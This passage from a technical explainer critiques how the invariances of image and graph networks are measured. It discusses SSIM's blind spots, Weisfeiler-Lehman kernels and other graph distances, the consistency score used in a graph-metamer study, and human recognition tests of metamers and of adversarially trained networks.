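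The brightness part depends mainly on relative change, as *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) shows. Doubling the brightness from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore has about the same effect as doubling it from 0.4 to 0.8. This imitates a property of human vision, but *Understanding SSIM* objects that the property concerns contrasts within one image rather than between two. The paper also demonstrates several cases where SSIM disagrees with what people see:

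- **Dark areas.** Black and a barely lighter shade (2 on a scale of 0 to 255) look the same but score only about 0.62. The same difference between two mid-greys gives 0.9999.
- **Colour.** On the SSIM website, its creators recommend converting colour images to grey first. Visibly different colours of similar brightness can then score 0.99.
- **Fine patterns.** A checkerboard with squares one pixel wide and its inverse score −0.996, although they can look identical at a normal viewing distance.
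- **Edges.** Scores near a strong edge can be close to 1 even when there is as much noise there as elsewhere.

SSIM also depends more on pixel values than its name suggests. *Understanding SSIM* cites experiments in which a version without the constants was closely related mathematically to the mean squared difference between pixels, and one measure could explain at least 93% of the variation in the other. *Rethinking Perceptual Similarity for Remote Sensing* (2026) reports that in an earlier study with 11,524 human comparisons, SSIM was close to chance at predicting people's choices on satellite photographs.

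The chance level of SSIM depends on how much of each image is empty, because two windows that are both completely black score 1. If 60% of the windows in two unrelated handwritten digits are black in both, and the rest score 0.1 on average, the overall score is 0.64. A metamer with an SSIM of 0.64 to its reference digit would then be no more similar to it than a random digit is.

### The Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel for graphs

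The *Weisfeiler-Lehman (WL) kernel* compares two graphs by describing the surroundings of each node and counting the descriptions they share. Shervashidze, Schweitzer and colleagues (2011), in *Weisfeiler-Lehman Graph Kernels*, compute it as follows:

1. Give every node a label, such as its type of atom. If the nodes have no types, give them all the same label, or use each node's degree (its number of neighbours).
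2. For each node, write down its own label followed by the sorted labels of its neighbours.
3. Replace each distinct description with a new short label, using the same replacements in both graphs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a chosen number of rounds.
5. For every label that has appeared in any round, including the starting labels, multiply its count in one graph by its count in the other. The sum of these products is the kernel.

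Each round takes time proportional to the number of edges, so the method is fast enough for large graphs. Comparing each graph with itself gives two more kernel values. Dividing the kernel value for the pair by the square root of the product of these two values gives the cosine of the two lists of label counts, a score between 0 and 1.

A four-node path joins its nodes in a line, and a four-node star joins one node to each of the other three. If all nodes start with the same label, each graph has four copies of it, which contributes 4 × 4 = 16 to the score. After one round, each node's label corresponds to its number of neighbours. The path has two nodes with one neighbour and two with two, while the star has three nodes with one neighbour and one with three. The graphs share only the label for one neighbour, which contributes 2 × 3 = 6.

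| | Starting label | After one round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path with star | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Path with itself | 16 | 4 + 4 | 24 |
| Star with itself | 16 | 9 + 1 | 26 |

The normalised score is 22/√(24 × 26), or 0.88, for two plainly different graphs. Most of it comes from the 16, which any two graphs with four nodes would get. The choice of starting labels and number of rounds therefore has a large effect on the score:

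| Rounds | Same starting label | Degree as starting label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.22 |

To judge how similar two graphs are from their WL score, readers need to know the settings used to compute it and the scores that unrelated graphs of similar size get with the same settings.

### A difference that the kernel and the network both miss

More rounds do not always help. In both a hexagon (six nodes joined in a ring) and a pair of separate triangles, every node has two neighbours. If all nodes start with the same label, they all get the same description in every round, so the two graphs score exactly 1 however many rounds there are. Using degrees as the starting labels gives the same result, since every degree is 2.

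Standard graph networks fail in the same way. In a *message-passing network*, each layer updates a node's activation from its current value and a combination of its neighbours' values. Suppose every node starts at 1 and each layer adds the neighbours' values to the node's own. Every node in both graphs then has the value 3 after one layer and 9 after two, so the sum over nodes is 54 for both the hexagon and the triangles. Other parameters would change these values, but the two graphs would still match.

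*Empowering GNNs via Edge-Aware Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm* (2022) explains that a message-passing network must give two graphs the same activation whenever WL relabelling cannot distinguish them. *A Novel Higher-order Weisfeiler-Lehman Graph Convolution* (2020) uses sets of triangles and sets of longer rings to prove that a related type of network cannot detect rings of any length.

The problem also affects real molecules. *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of decalin and bicyclopentyl, which message-passing networks cannot tell apart. Both have the formula C₁₀H₁₈, but the carbon atoms form two hexagons with a shared side in decalin and two pentagons joined by a bond in bicyclopentyl. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reports that such failures are rare among random graphs, since relabelling distinguishes almost all of them. This does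 not rule out failures on molecules and other regular structures, which are not random.

Giving nodes different attributes can solve the problem, but not always. *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes* (2026) proves that for certain pairs of ring graphs with a prime number of nodes, at least seven, relabelling fails only if all the nodes have the same colour. With six nodes, if the hexagon is coloured red, green, blue, red, green, blue in order and each triangle has one node of each colour, every red node has one green and one blue neighbour in both graphs. The same holds for the other colours, so the graphs still get identical labels.

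If a researcher used the WL kernel to check matched activations, the hexagon and the triangles would score as identical inputs. The network's identical treatment of them would then look appropriate even in a task where triangles matter, such as finding groups of mutual friends. The kernel can reveal invariances that a network learned in training, but not those that follow from message passing itself.

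### Other ways to compare graphs

*Graph edit distance* is the smallest number of changes, such as adding or removing an edge, that turns one graph into another. If the hexagon's nodes are numbered 1 to 6 around the ring, removing edges 3–4 and 6–1 and adding 1–3 and 4–6 produces the two triangles. These four edits are the minimum, because both graphs have six edges, so every removal needs a matching addition, and removing only one edge leaves the ring's nodes connected. If every edit has a positive weight, the distance is zero only for graphs with identical structure and labels.

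This accuracy takes a lot of computation because any node in one graph may correspond to any node in the other. Two six-node graphs can be matched in 720 ways, and two 20-node graphs in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Some algorithms avoid trying every match, but no known method is fast for every large graph. Shervashidze and colleagues add that it is hard to decide how heavily to weight each type of edit. The problem is much easier for metamers made by changing only edges. Node 5 in the metamer is still node 5 in the reference, so the researcher can count the edges that differ.

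*Subgraph counts* record how often small patterns occur. The hexagon contains no triangles and the other graph contains two, so counting triangles separates them. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* reports that message-passing networks cannot count connected patterns of three or more nodes other than stars, so subgraph counts are a useful complement to them. The computation required grows quickly with the size of the pattern, though sampling can reduce it. A graph with 1,000 nodes has about 166 million sets of three nodes and 8 trillion sets of five.

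Counts also miss some differences. For example, the path and the star both contain no triangles. *Message Passing on the Edge* (2025) describes a subtler case with 16 nodes arranged in a circle. One graph joins nodes that are 1, 2 or 4 steps apart, and the other joins nodes that are 1, 3 or 4 steps apart. Every node in both graphs has six neighbours and belongs to six triangles. The difference appears only when we count the triangles each edge belongs to, which is one, two or three in the first graph and always two in the second.

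*Tree Mover's Distance* (Chuang and Jegelka, 2022) introduces a distance between graphs that combines features and structure. For each node, it builds a tree with the node at the top, its neighbours below, their neighbours below them, and so on to a chosen depth. The distance between two trees is the difference between the attributes of their top nodes, plus a weight times the smallest total distance that can be achieved by pairing their branches. A branch without a partner is paired with a blank one, whose attribute is zero. The distance between two graphs is the smallest total distance that can be achieved by pairing all their trees.

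Suppose every attribute and weight is 1 for the path and the star, and the depth is 2. The distance between two trees is then the difference between their roots' numbers of neighbours. The path's nodes have 1, 1, 2 and 2 neighbours, and the star's have 1, 1, 1 and 3. Pairing them in this order gives a total distance of 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.

The WL kernel treats two labels as either equal or different, while tree mover's distance changes gradually with the attributes. But the distance between the hexagon and the triangles is still zero, because all their trees are the same. Chuang and Jegelka wanted it to fail on the same graphs as the network, so that it could predict how the network responds to a change. They proved that for GIN, a common message-passing network, the change in output is at most the distance times a constant that depends on the network's layers. This makes the distance good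 for studying over-sensitivity. It can also show that a network has learned to ignore a difference that its design allows it to detect, but it cannot reveal differences that the design prevents the network from detecting.

| Measure | Path and star | Hexagon and two triangles | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WL kernel, one round, same starting label | 0.88 | 1 | Proportional to edges |
| Tree mover's distance, depth 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.34 seconds per pair at about 30 nodes, 32 seconds at about 284 |
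| Number of triangles | 0 and 0 | 0 and 2 | Grows quickly with pattern size |
| Graph edit distance | 2 | 4 | Impractical for many large graphs |

### Choosing a metric and its chance level

A metric for checking a model's invariance must be able to detect differences that the model may miss. Researchers can test this beforehand on pairs of inputs known to differ: a hexagon and two separate triangles for a message-passing network, two colours of equal brightness for an image network, or an instruction and its reversal for a language model. If the metric rates such a pair as nearly identical, it needs to be used with another metric that tells them apart, such as a triangle count alongside a Weisfeiler-Leman (WL) score.

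The score also has to be compared with a chance level, computed from pairs of unrelated inputs. Each of these null pairs takes as long to score as a real pair, so speed matters when choosing a metric. At 32 seconds a pair, tree mover's distance would take about 89 hours for 10,000 null pairs.

The null pairs should share whatever the search kept fixed. If a search for graph metamers preserves each node's degree, the null graphs should be random rewirings that preserve it too. For the hexagon, every such rewiring is either another hexagon or two triangles. All of them have a WL score of 1 with the original, so the chance level equals the maximum and the score provides no information.

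## Combining the measurements: the graph network study

Xu and colleagues searched for metamers of graph networks and scored their feature similarity and structural similarity to the original inputs. They combined each similarity with the agreement between the model's predictions into a single number, the *consistency score*. Many of the metamers had very different features from the originals but received nearly the same predictions. However, the consistency score is difficult to interpret, and the structural results do not support the conclusion Xu and colleagues draw from them.

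### The networks and the data

Each network in the study receives one large graph and predicts a class for every node. In Cora, for example, the nodes are 2,708 research papers and the edges are citations. *Feature Overcorrelation in Deep Graph Neural Networks* (2022) lists 1,433 attributes per node, which mark the words each paper contains, and seven classes, which are research topics.

*Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016) describes the *graph convolutional network* (GCN). For each node, a GCN layer takes a weighted average of the values of the node and its neighbours, multiplies the result by learned weights, and applies a function such as ReLU.

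The averaging itself creates invariances. Suppose three papers are all linked to one another, and only the first contains the word "neuron". The average over each paper and its two neighbours is 1/3 for all three. Moving the word to the second paper leaves every average at 1/3, although the attributes before and after the move, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), have a cosine similarity of 0. This doesn't depend on the learned weights, so an untrained network would also be invariant to the change.

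Xu and colleagues tested GCN and five other designs. ChebNet can combine information from nodes several steps away in one layer. GraphSAGE processes a node's own values separately from its neighbours'. GIN adds neighbours' values instead of averaging them, which preserves more information. GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and Graphormer adapts the transformer to graphs.

Three of the five datasets, Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, are citation networks in which linked papers usually share a class. In the other two, Squirrel and Chameleon, the nodes are Wikipedia articles, the attributes mark which nouns each article contains, and the five classes are levels of monthly traffic. Linked articles often belong to different classes. PubMed has continuous attributes, while the other four datasets use zeros and ones.

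In the main experiment, Xu and colleagues kept the edges fixed, started from random attributes and used gradient descent to match the first-layer activations of the original graph. They averaged the results over five runs.

### The consistency score

Let S be the cosine similarity between the original attributes and the metamer's, and let M be the proportion of nodes that get the same predicted class from both. The consistency score is

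C = S·M + (1 − S)(1 − M)

If S and M were the probabilities of two independent events, C would be the probability that both happen or neither does. Xu and colleagues intend C to be high when similar inputs get the same predictions or dissimilar inputs get different ones. For GCN on Cora, S is 0.114 and M is 0.964, so C is 0.110 + 0.032, or about 0.14.

The table gives S and then M for every combination.

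| Network | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.114, 0.964 | 0.080, 0.961 | 0.222, 0.999 | 0.050, 0.843 | 0.075, 0.888 |
| ChebNet | 0.148, 0.960 | 0.106, 0.950 | 0.243, 0.999 | 0.050, 0.863 | 0.101, 0.918 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.126, 0.959 | 0.100, 0.947 | 0.212, 0.999 | 0.058, 0.894 | 0.054, 0.914 |
| GIN | 0.104, 0.971 | 0.091, 0.963 | 0.193, 0.998 | 0.023, 0.909 | 0.023, 0.875 |
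| GAT | 0.150, 0.950 | 0.128, 0.940 | 0.419, 0.999 | 0.324, 0.817 | 0.188, 0.856 |
| Graphormer | 0.148, 0.946 | 0.140, 0.932 | 0.427, 0.998 | 0.463, 0.828 | 0.197, 0.861 |

The consistency scores range from 0.11 for GIN on Squirrel to 0.48 for Graphormer on the same dataset. Every network kept more than 80% of its predictions, even when the cosine similarity of the attributes was only 0.023.

GAT and Graphormer had clearly higher S than the other models on PubMed, Squirrel and Chameleon. Xu and colleagues suggest that learned edge weights increase the rank of the Jacobian, which leaves fewer invisible directions. This explanation is still a hypothesis, because the number of outputs limits the rank whether or not the edge weights are learned, and the study does not report measured ranks.

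GIN had the lowest S on four of the five datasets, although it is designed to give different neighbourhoods different activations. This is possible because activations can differ and still be very close, as in language models.

### What raises and lowers the score

When M is 1, the score C equals S. On PubMed, where M is almost 1, GCN has an S of 0.222 and a C of 0.223, so combining M and S adds almost nothing.

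When M is lower, the score can move in the wrong direction. The formula is equivalent to

C = ½ + 2(S − ½)(M − ½)

When S is below ½, as it is in all 30 combinations in the table, the score C would improve if the metamer matched fewer predictions (a lower M). For GCN, Squirrel has the least similar inputs of the five datasets, with an S of 0.050. But its M of 0.843 gives it a C of 0.19, the second highest, ahead of Cora's 0.14.

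A low M in this experiment mainly indicates that the search matched the activations poorly. Since the edges are fixed, an exact match of the first-layer activations would give an M of 1. On Squirrel, about 820 of the 5,201 nodes changed class, so the match was not exact. A search therefore scores better when it fails to match the activations.

Xu and colleagues attribute the lower M on Squirrel and Chameleon to the networks' low accuracy there. M compares a network's predictions with its own earlier predictions, so wrong answers do not lower it directly. But an inaccurate network may be less confident, and then a small error in the activations could change more of its predictions.

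The two datasets also contain many duplicate nodes. Platonov, Diskin and colleagues (2023), in *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily*, found that 2,978 of Squirrel's nodes and 1,387 of Chameleon's 2,277 had the same neighbours and the same traffic as other nodes. Copies appeared in both the training and the test data, so a network could get test answers right by recognising a neighbourhood from the training data. Removing the duplicates changed the ranking of models by accuracy, and the best of 17 models on Squirrel fell to tenth. Rankings of invariance on these datasets should also be checked without the duplicates.

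The score also assumes that dissimilar inputs should get different predictions. This is often false, because two papers on the same topic can have few words in common. A perfect classifier would give both the right class, so M would be 1, but its score would be low simply because S was low.

In *WILTing Trees*, Negishi, Gärtner and Welke (2025) provide evidence that a network can perform well without its activations reflecting the structural similarity between inputs. They trained 48 message-passing networks on tasks such as predicting whether a molecule causes mutations. Training consistently brought graphs with similar labels closer together in activation space, and the networks that did this better were usually more accurate. Training did not consistently make distances between activations agree with structural distances between graphs, and such agreement was not associated with better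 performance.

Negative cosines are also a problem because they can push the score outside the range from 0 to 1. If S is −0.5, the score is −0.5 when M is 1 and 1.5 when M is 0. This cannot happen with attributes that are never negative, but it can if a researcher centres them first.

### Chance levels for both numbers

S and M are easier to interpret separately, provided that each comes with a chance level.

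If each Cora paper contained 18 of the 1,433 words, and all words were equally common, the chance level of S would be about 0.013, and GCN's 0.114 would be nine times as high. But the search favours common words from the start. It draws each starting value from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of that word's column, then sets the highest values in the whole table to one. A word in 20% of papers has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, while a word in 1% of papers has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of about 0.1. With a cut-off of 0.8, the common word would start as a one in about 7% of papers, and the rare word in almost none.

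If all the starting 1s were for words that occur in 20% of papers, about a fifth of them would match 1s in the original, and the starting cosine would be about 0.2, which is higher than GCN's final value. The real figure depends on the word frequencies, so researchers should report the cosine both before and after the search.

M can also be high by chance. If a network puts 90% of nodes in one class and 10% in another, two unrelated sets of predictions agree on average on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of the nodes. A researcher can find the chance level for a real network by shuffling the attributes between nodes, keeping the edges fixed and counting how many predictions stay the same. The activation error should accompany both numbers, since it shows how closely the metamer's activations match those of the original input.

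### Depth, width and attempts to reduce invariance

Xu and colleagues also trained four-layer networks and matched the first, second or third layer. The consistency score fell with depth in all four designs they tested, on all five datasets. This is not surprising, because the set of exactly matching inputs cannot shrink from one layer to the next, and each layer combines information from a wider neighbourhood than the one before.

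For GAT on PubMed, the metamers' attributes looked less like the originals at each deeper layer, but the activation similarity remained 98.71%. If this figure is a cosine, the relative error is at least 0.16. The search minimises the squared relative error, and if the figure is 1 minus that quantity, the relative error is 0.11. Either would be a rather loose match. The activations of different nodes also tend to become similar in deep graph networks (*oversmoothing*), so unrelated inputs might score nearly as high. The study gives no null distribution to test this.

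Xu and colleagues tried four ways to make the networks less invariant:

- **Wider layers.** They compared 16, 32 and 64 values per node.
- **ELU instead of ReLU.** For a negative input z, ELU returns eᶻ − 1 instead of zero, so its slope is never exactly zero.
- **Residual connections.** These add a layer's input to its output, which is meant to increase the rank of the Jacobian.
- **Adversarial training.** This trains the network on inputs altered to cause mistakes, also with the aim of increasing the rank.

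All four changes raised the consistency score C, and adversarial training gave the most stable improvement. But the results for these changes include only C, which can rise because S rises or because M falls. For example, if S for GCN on Cora stayed at 0.114 and M fell from 0.964 to 0.80, C would rise from 0.14 to 0.27, even though the metamer's attributes would be no more similar to the original's.

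This is a plausible concern for wider layers because the search has more values to match, but the number of invisible directions hardly changes. With 1,433 attributes, a layer with 16 outputs has at least 1,417 invisible directions per node, and one with 64 has at least 1,369, about 3% fewer. ELU's effect may be limited too. Its slope at −5 is only 0.007, so a fairly large change in its input there could keep the output within the tolerance.

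### Retraining networks on each other's metamers

Xu and colleagues also tested whether one network's metamers are useful for training the others. They retrained all six designs on each design's metamers of the PubMed graph, then measured accuracy on the original test data.

GraphSAGE's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 71.1% when it was trained on GAT's metamers, the largest drop for any of the networks. GCN fell from 78.4% to 73.5% on the same metamers, while ChebNet and GIN improved slightly. These effects are more modest than Xu and colleagues suggest when they describe a dramatic drop for GraphSAGE and call GAT's metamers the most disruptive for all models. All 36 accuracies were between 71.1% and 78.4%, while random guessing among PubMed's three classes would give about 33%.

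Networks trained on the altered attributes classified the original papers almost as well as before, so the metamers must have kept most of the information the task requires. This makes it harder to argue that the original networks had discarded something important. A control with shuffled attributes would show how much of the accuracy comes from the edges, which were the same throughout.

### Whether structural metamers exist

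For the structural test, Xu and colleagues fixed the attributes and searched over the edges instead, using GCN and ChebNet. They measured similarity with the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel, using each node's number of neighbours as its starting label. The similarity was close to 100%, but only about 80% of predictions matched. They conclude that even small structural changes can greatly alter the activations, and suggest that these models have no structural metamers.

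The structural changes could have been large despite a kernel score near 100%, because the kernel ignores which node is which. A node classifier does depend on node identity, since each node has its own attributes. For example, suppose the path 1–2–3–4 is rewired as 3–1–4–2. Both graphs are four-node paths, so their kernel score is 1, but they have no edges in common. If the attributes of nodes 1 to 4 are 3, 1, 1 and 1, the sums over each node's neighbours change from (1, 4, 2, 1) to (2, 1, 3, 4). Counting the edges that the metamer shares with the original would have detected such changes.

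The consistency score C does not reflect the problem. Because S is near 1, C is close to M, or about 0.8, so the unsuccessful structural search scores much better than any of the 30 feature searches.

The low M shows that the search missed even the exact match that the original graph provides, so its failure on two networks is weak evidence that no other match exists. There are also roughly 10¹⁷⁷⁰⁰ possible graphs for Cora, since its 2,708 nodes form about 3.7 million pairs and its 5,429 edges could be placed among any of them.

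The suggestion is false as a general claim about graph networks, because the hexagon and the two triangles are exact structural metamers for message-passing networks.

*A Topological characterisation of Weisfeiler-Leman equivalence classes* (Bamberger, 2022) gives a method for producing many more. The method copies each node of a small graph several times and connects the copies so that each has the same kinds of neighbours as the original node. For example, with two copies of a triangle, connecting the matching copies produces two separate triangles, while crossing the connections on one side produces a hexagon. For suitable starting graphs with one more edge than nodes, d copies give at least (d − 1)! different connected graphs, so five copies give at least 24 and ten give at least 362,880.

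Bamberger trained five of the designs in Xu and colleagues' study, all except Graphormer, to tell apart three such 45-node graphs. When every node had the same attribute, or its number of neighbours as its attribute, each network gave all three graphs the same activation and classified only one correctly. When the nodes had random or unique attributes, every network classified all three correctly. Real graphs such as Cora have varied attributes, so these examples do not prove that Cora has a structural metamer.

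Other evidence shows that graph networks can ignore structural changes that matter. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) generated graphs from a known rule in which nodes of the same class are more likely to be linked. The rule determines a node's most probable class from its attributes and edges, and this was treated as the correct class. Gosch and colleagues linked nodes to members of the other class and checked whether the networks' predictions changed when the correct class did. With weakly informative attributes, about 30% of GCN's measured robustness to these changes came from keeping its prediction after the correct class had changed. Combining GCN with label propagation, which spreads known labels along the edges, reduced this to about 21%.

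They also tested GCN on Cora-ML, a citation graph for which no such rule is known. Most predictions stayed the same through several times as many edge changes as the node had edges. For nodes with one edge, the median was more than ten changes. They altered the edges of one node at a time and compared predictions rather than activations, so these tests do not establish structural metamers either. But they show that GCN's predictions can be insensitive to large local changes in structure.

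Graph networks can also be over-sensitive to structure. *Graph Neural Networks Are Not Continuous Across Graph Resolutions* (Koke, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that common designs produce very different activations for graphs that represent the same object at different levels of detail. A search for metamers cannot reveal this error, because it finds only different inputs with the same activation.

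Changes with a provable effect can test for both errors, but the result depends on which changes the researcher chooses. In the spanning-tree experiment by Dong and Qin, invariance training made a network less responsive to added material that changed the answer. When they changed the answer by lowering an edge's weight instead, the network still responded about 99.5% of the time. Testing only edge weights would have missed this drop in responsiveness. Dong and Qin also avoided the drop by splitting each graph wherever removing a single node would disconnect it and running the conventionally trained network on each part separately. This eliminated every wrongly changed prediction they had observed and preserved the network's accuracy and its responses to both kinds of answer-changing edit.

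### The comparison with human perception

No people took part in the graph study. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the attributes are not directly interpretable, and they use cosine similarity as a substitute for human judgment. They still describe their results as a gap between graph networks and human perception, following Feather and colleagues' work on images and sounds.

The comparison is therefore an analogy. A person can recognise a photograph of a dog and notice when its metamer looks like noise, but would struggle to recognise even an unaltered table of zeros and ones with 2,708 rows and 1,433 columns. Gosch and colleagues make the same point about large graphs, which is why they used a known rule instead of human judgement.

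## Asking people whether the inputs match

Researchers can test image and sound metamers directly by asking people what they perceive, which they can't do with large graphs. The result depends on which question they ask and how they made the metamer.

### Why researchers ask for recognition

Feather and colleagues asked people to name what the metamer showed, not to judge whether it was the same as its reference, because a same-or-different test is too strict for a network that has only learned to classify. A person can reject a match because of any visible difference, such as the colour of a dog's collar, which a dog classifier is right to ignore. Even a network with exactly the invariances that people use to recognise dogs would fail a same-or-different test.

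Recognition is a more lenient test than requiring a metamer to look identical to the original photograph, so failing it is stronger evidence of a mismatch. Anyone who can't tell that a metamer is meant to be a dog could easily tell the two images apart, so a network that fails the recognition test would fail the stricter test too.

Passing the recognition test is weak evidence that a network's invariances match people's. A network that copied its input unchanged would pass, because its only metamer would be the reference itself. The test also misses differences within a category. If the metamer of a terrier looks like a poodle, participants will correctly answer "dog", even though the network has discarded the information that distinguishes the breeds.

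### Recognition falls with depth

Feather and colleagues ran the first large set of experiments of this kind, on networks from 2023 or earlier. They chose 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, boat and clock, and made metamers of them from several layers of each network. Participants saw each photograph only once, either unaltered or as a metamer, so that seeing the original could not help them recognize its metamer. Each image appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern. The participant then clicked one of 16 category icons, so random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time.

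Twenty-two people judged metamers from five standard image networks, and 21 judged metamers from five networks trained on larger datasets. In the hearing experiment, 20 people listened to two-second clips of speech or to metamers of such clips, made with two networks trained to recognise words. They typed the word in the middle of the clip, choosing from a list of 793, so a random guess would be right about 0.13% of the time.

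In all 12 networks, people were worse at recognising metamers from deeper layers. They recognised metamers from early layers well, since these closely resembled the originals. With metamers from the last layers of the image networks, they did little better than guessing, and their wrong answers had no reliable pattern. The networks classified the same metamers about as accurately as the originals, as the acceptance conditions require. How closely a metamer's activations matched those of its original did not predict whether people recognised it.

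Neither training with labels nor the tendency of image networks to rely on texture more than shape explains the result. Feather and colleagues tested four *self-supervised* networks, which learn without labels, for example by giving two crops of one photograph similar activations. Recognition again fell towards chance at the final layers, although some of these networks did better than networks trained with labels at intermediate layers. Training on stylised photographs, whose altered textures are a poor clue to the category, reduces the reliance on texture, but it did not make metamers any more recognisable.

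Choosing from a short list can inflate scores. Suppose a metamer is too distorted to recognise, but its long, thin outline rules out 12 of the 16 categories. People who guess among the other four will be right 25% of the time. The usual correction for guessing, (score − 1/16)/(1 − 1/16), assumes blind guesses, so it would still imply that they recognised the metamer 20% of the time. Inflation can't explain scores near chance, but it makes intermediate scores look better than they are. A list of 793 words allows much less inflation.

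### The effect of adversarial training

Feather and colleagues tested five image networks that had undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns from images slightly altered to mislead it. People recognised these networks' metamers significantly more often than those of standard networks. Training with random alterations of the same size had no such effect, so noisy training images alone do not explain the benefit. Adversarial training also made metamers more recognisable for most of the hearing networks. But in every network, late-layer metamers remained harder to recognise than natural images or sounds.

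Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, found an even larger effect with a different task. People saw a metamer and chose whether it looked more like the reference or the random noise the search had started from. They chose the reference for 99.5% of metamers from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but for only 5.3% of those from a standard one. When they matched each metamer to one of three photographs, where guessing gives 33.3%, they scored 99.5% for the adversarially trained model and 38.4% for the standard one. These tasks are easier than naming an object, because patches of the right colour in the right place may be enough. The near-perfect scores are therefore compatible with the imperfect recognition Feather and colleagues found.

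Robustness, the ability to resist such misleading alterations, does not seem to be what makes metamers recognisable. Among 25 adversarially trained image networks, Feather and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between robustness and recognisability, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.099). With so few networks, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6, so this result alone is inconclusive.

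Comparing equally robust networks is more informative. Feather and colleagues made two versions of AlexNet, an older image network. One filtered out fine detail before each reduction in resolution, and the other began with fixed filters modelled on the primate visual cortex. The two were about equally robust, but people recognised the first version's metamers much more often, mainly at intermediate layers. Nanda and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-18 and VGG16 on small photographs. Under attack, ResNet-18 classified 51% of images correctly and VGG16 48%, but people judged 96% of ResNet-18's metamers closer to the reference and only 39% of VGG16's.

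A network can be robust without having recognisable metamers, and vice versa, because the two properties concern different errors. A robust network gives the same label to images that people cannot tell apart, which avoids one kind of over-sensitivity. Metamers are images that the network treats as equivalent, and for them to be recognisable, people must also give them the same label. This requires the network to avoid over-invariance.

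People also tended to recognise the metamers that other networks recognised. Feather and colleagues found a strong correlation between human and network recognition across 219 layers of image networks and 144 layers of hearing networks, which suggests that many of the invariances are specific to one network rather than required by the task. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this, since matching several networks at once produced more recognisable late-layer metamers.

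Each person might also have peculiar invariances, and then the results would not reveal a difference between people and networks. Researchers cannot check this with the same method, because it requires access to the activations inside a person's brain. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and design reduced networks' peculiar invariances, so a recognition system need not have them. This makes the objection less likely, but does not show that people lack such invariances.

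### When robustness causes over-invariance

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) argue in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that adversarial training can also make a network more over-invariant. They studied networks designed to keep the same prediction whenever a change to the image stays within a set limit. The limit may apply to the change in each pixel's brightness, the number of altered pixels or the overall distance between the original and altered images.

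The limit can cause errors when it exceeds the *margin*, the smallest change that gives an input a different true class. Suppose a number is "high" if it is above 5 and "low" otherwise, so the input 4.8 has a margin of 0.2. If the limit is 0.4, a model that correctly calls 4.8 "low" must give the same answer for every change of up to 0.4, so it wrongly calls 5.1 "low" too. A limit of 0.1 would avoid this mistake. With images, however, a low limit can leave a model over-sensitive, because a harmless change, such as shifting a digit sideways, can alter the pixels more than a change of class does.

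For example, one defence for handwritten digits turns every pixel with brightness above 0.5 white and the rest black before classification, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Changing a pure black or white pixel by 0.4 then has no effect. But a grey stroke with brightness 0.4 can turn a 1 into a 4 for a human reader, and the defence erases that stroke before the network receives the image.

To create such images automatically, Jacobsen and colleagues shifted, rotated and resized training digits from other classes, picked the result closest to the original image, and altered the original to resemble it. Forty people each classified 100 images, half of them unaltered. One method changed as few pixels as possible, about 26 on average, and people's most common answer changed to a different digit for 55 of 100 images. The other method changed each pixel by at most 0.3, and the most common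 answer changed for 21 of 100.

The 2019 paper's comparison of networks gave less clear results than its title suggests. On images where altering a few pixels had changed the class people saw, an undefended network agreed with the new human label 54% of the time. Five robust networks agreed between 27% and 58% of the time, two of them slightly more often than the undefended one. On the other images whose class had changed for people, almost every network was always wrong, with or without a defence.

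Tramèr and colleagues, the same five researchers, provided stronger evidence a year later. Their undefended network agreed with people on 80% of the first kind of image and 33% of the second, and every robust network agreed with them less on both. They also trained a series of networks with different limits, and agreement with people fell as the limit rose.

A mathematical guarantee of robustness did not ensure that a network agreed with people. One network was proven to be at least 87% accurate on the test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On 100 images altered within that limit, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but the human labels only 63% of the time. On 50 images that a researcher had altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but its accuracy figure is based on the original labels, even when the change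 has turned the image into another digit. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data increased robust networks' agreement with people, but those trained with large limits still did worse than an undefended network.

These results don't contradict the benefits that Feather and colleagues found, because the tests use different inputs. Feather and colleagues started from noise and matched an internal layer, without limiting how far the input could be from the reference. The digit experiments stayed close to the original and compared only final predictions. As Tramèr and colleagues point out, over-invariance in a network's final predictions implies nothing about its internal layers.

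The limits used in training also differed greatly. The digit tests allowed changes of 0.3 or 0.4 per pixel, while two of Feather and colleagues' ResNet-50 networks were trained with limits of about 0.016 and 0.03. A third had a limit of 3 on the Euclidean distance between images. In two ImageNet examples from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing the main object with a piece of fruit changed the image by a distance of 19 or 22, far above that limit, although smaller objects have smaller margins. Exceeding the margin doesn't fully explain over-invariance, however, because even digit networks trained with limits below 0.1 were more over-invariant than the undefended network.

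### Strange inputs and the choice of search

Many late-layer metamers look like noise, and users are unlikely to submit anything similar. These metamers show that the network discards information people rely on, but they may not predict its mistakes on ordinary photographs well. This objection applies less to the altered digits, since people could still read many of them as digits.

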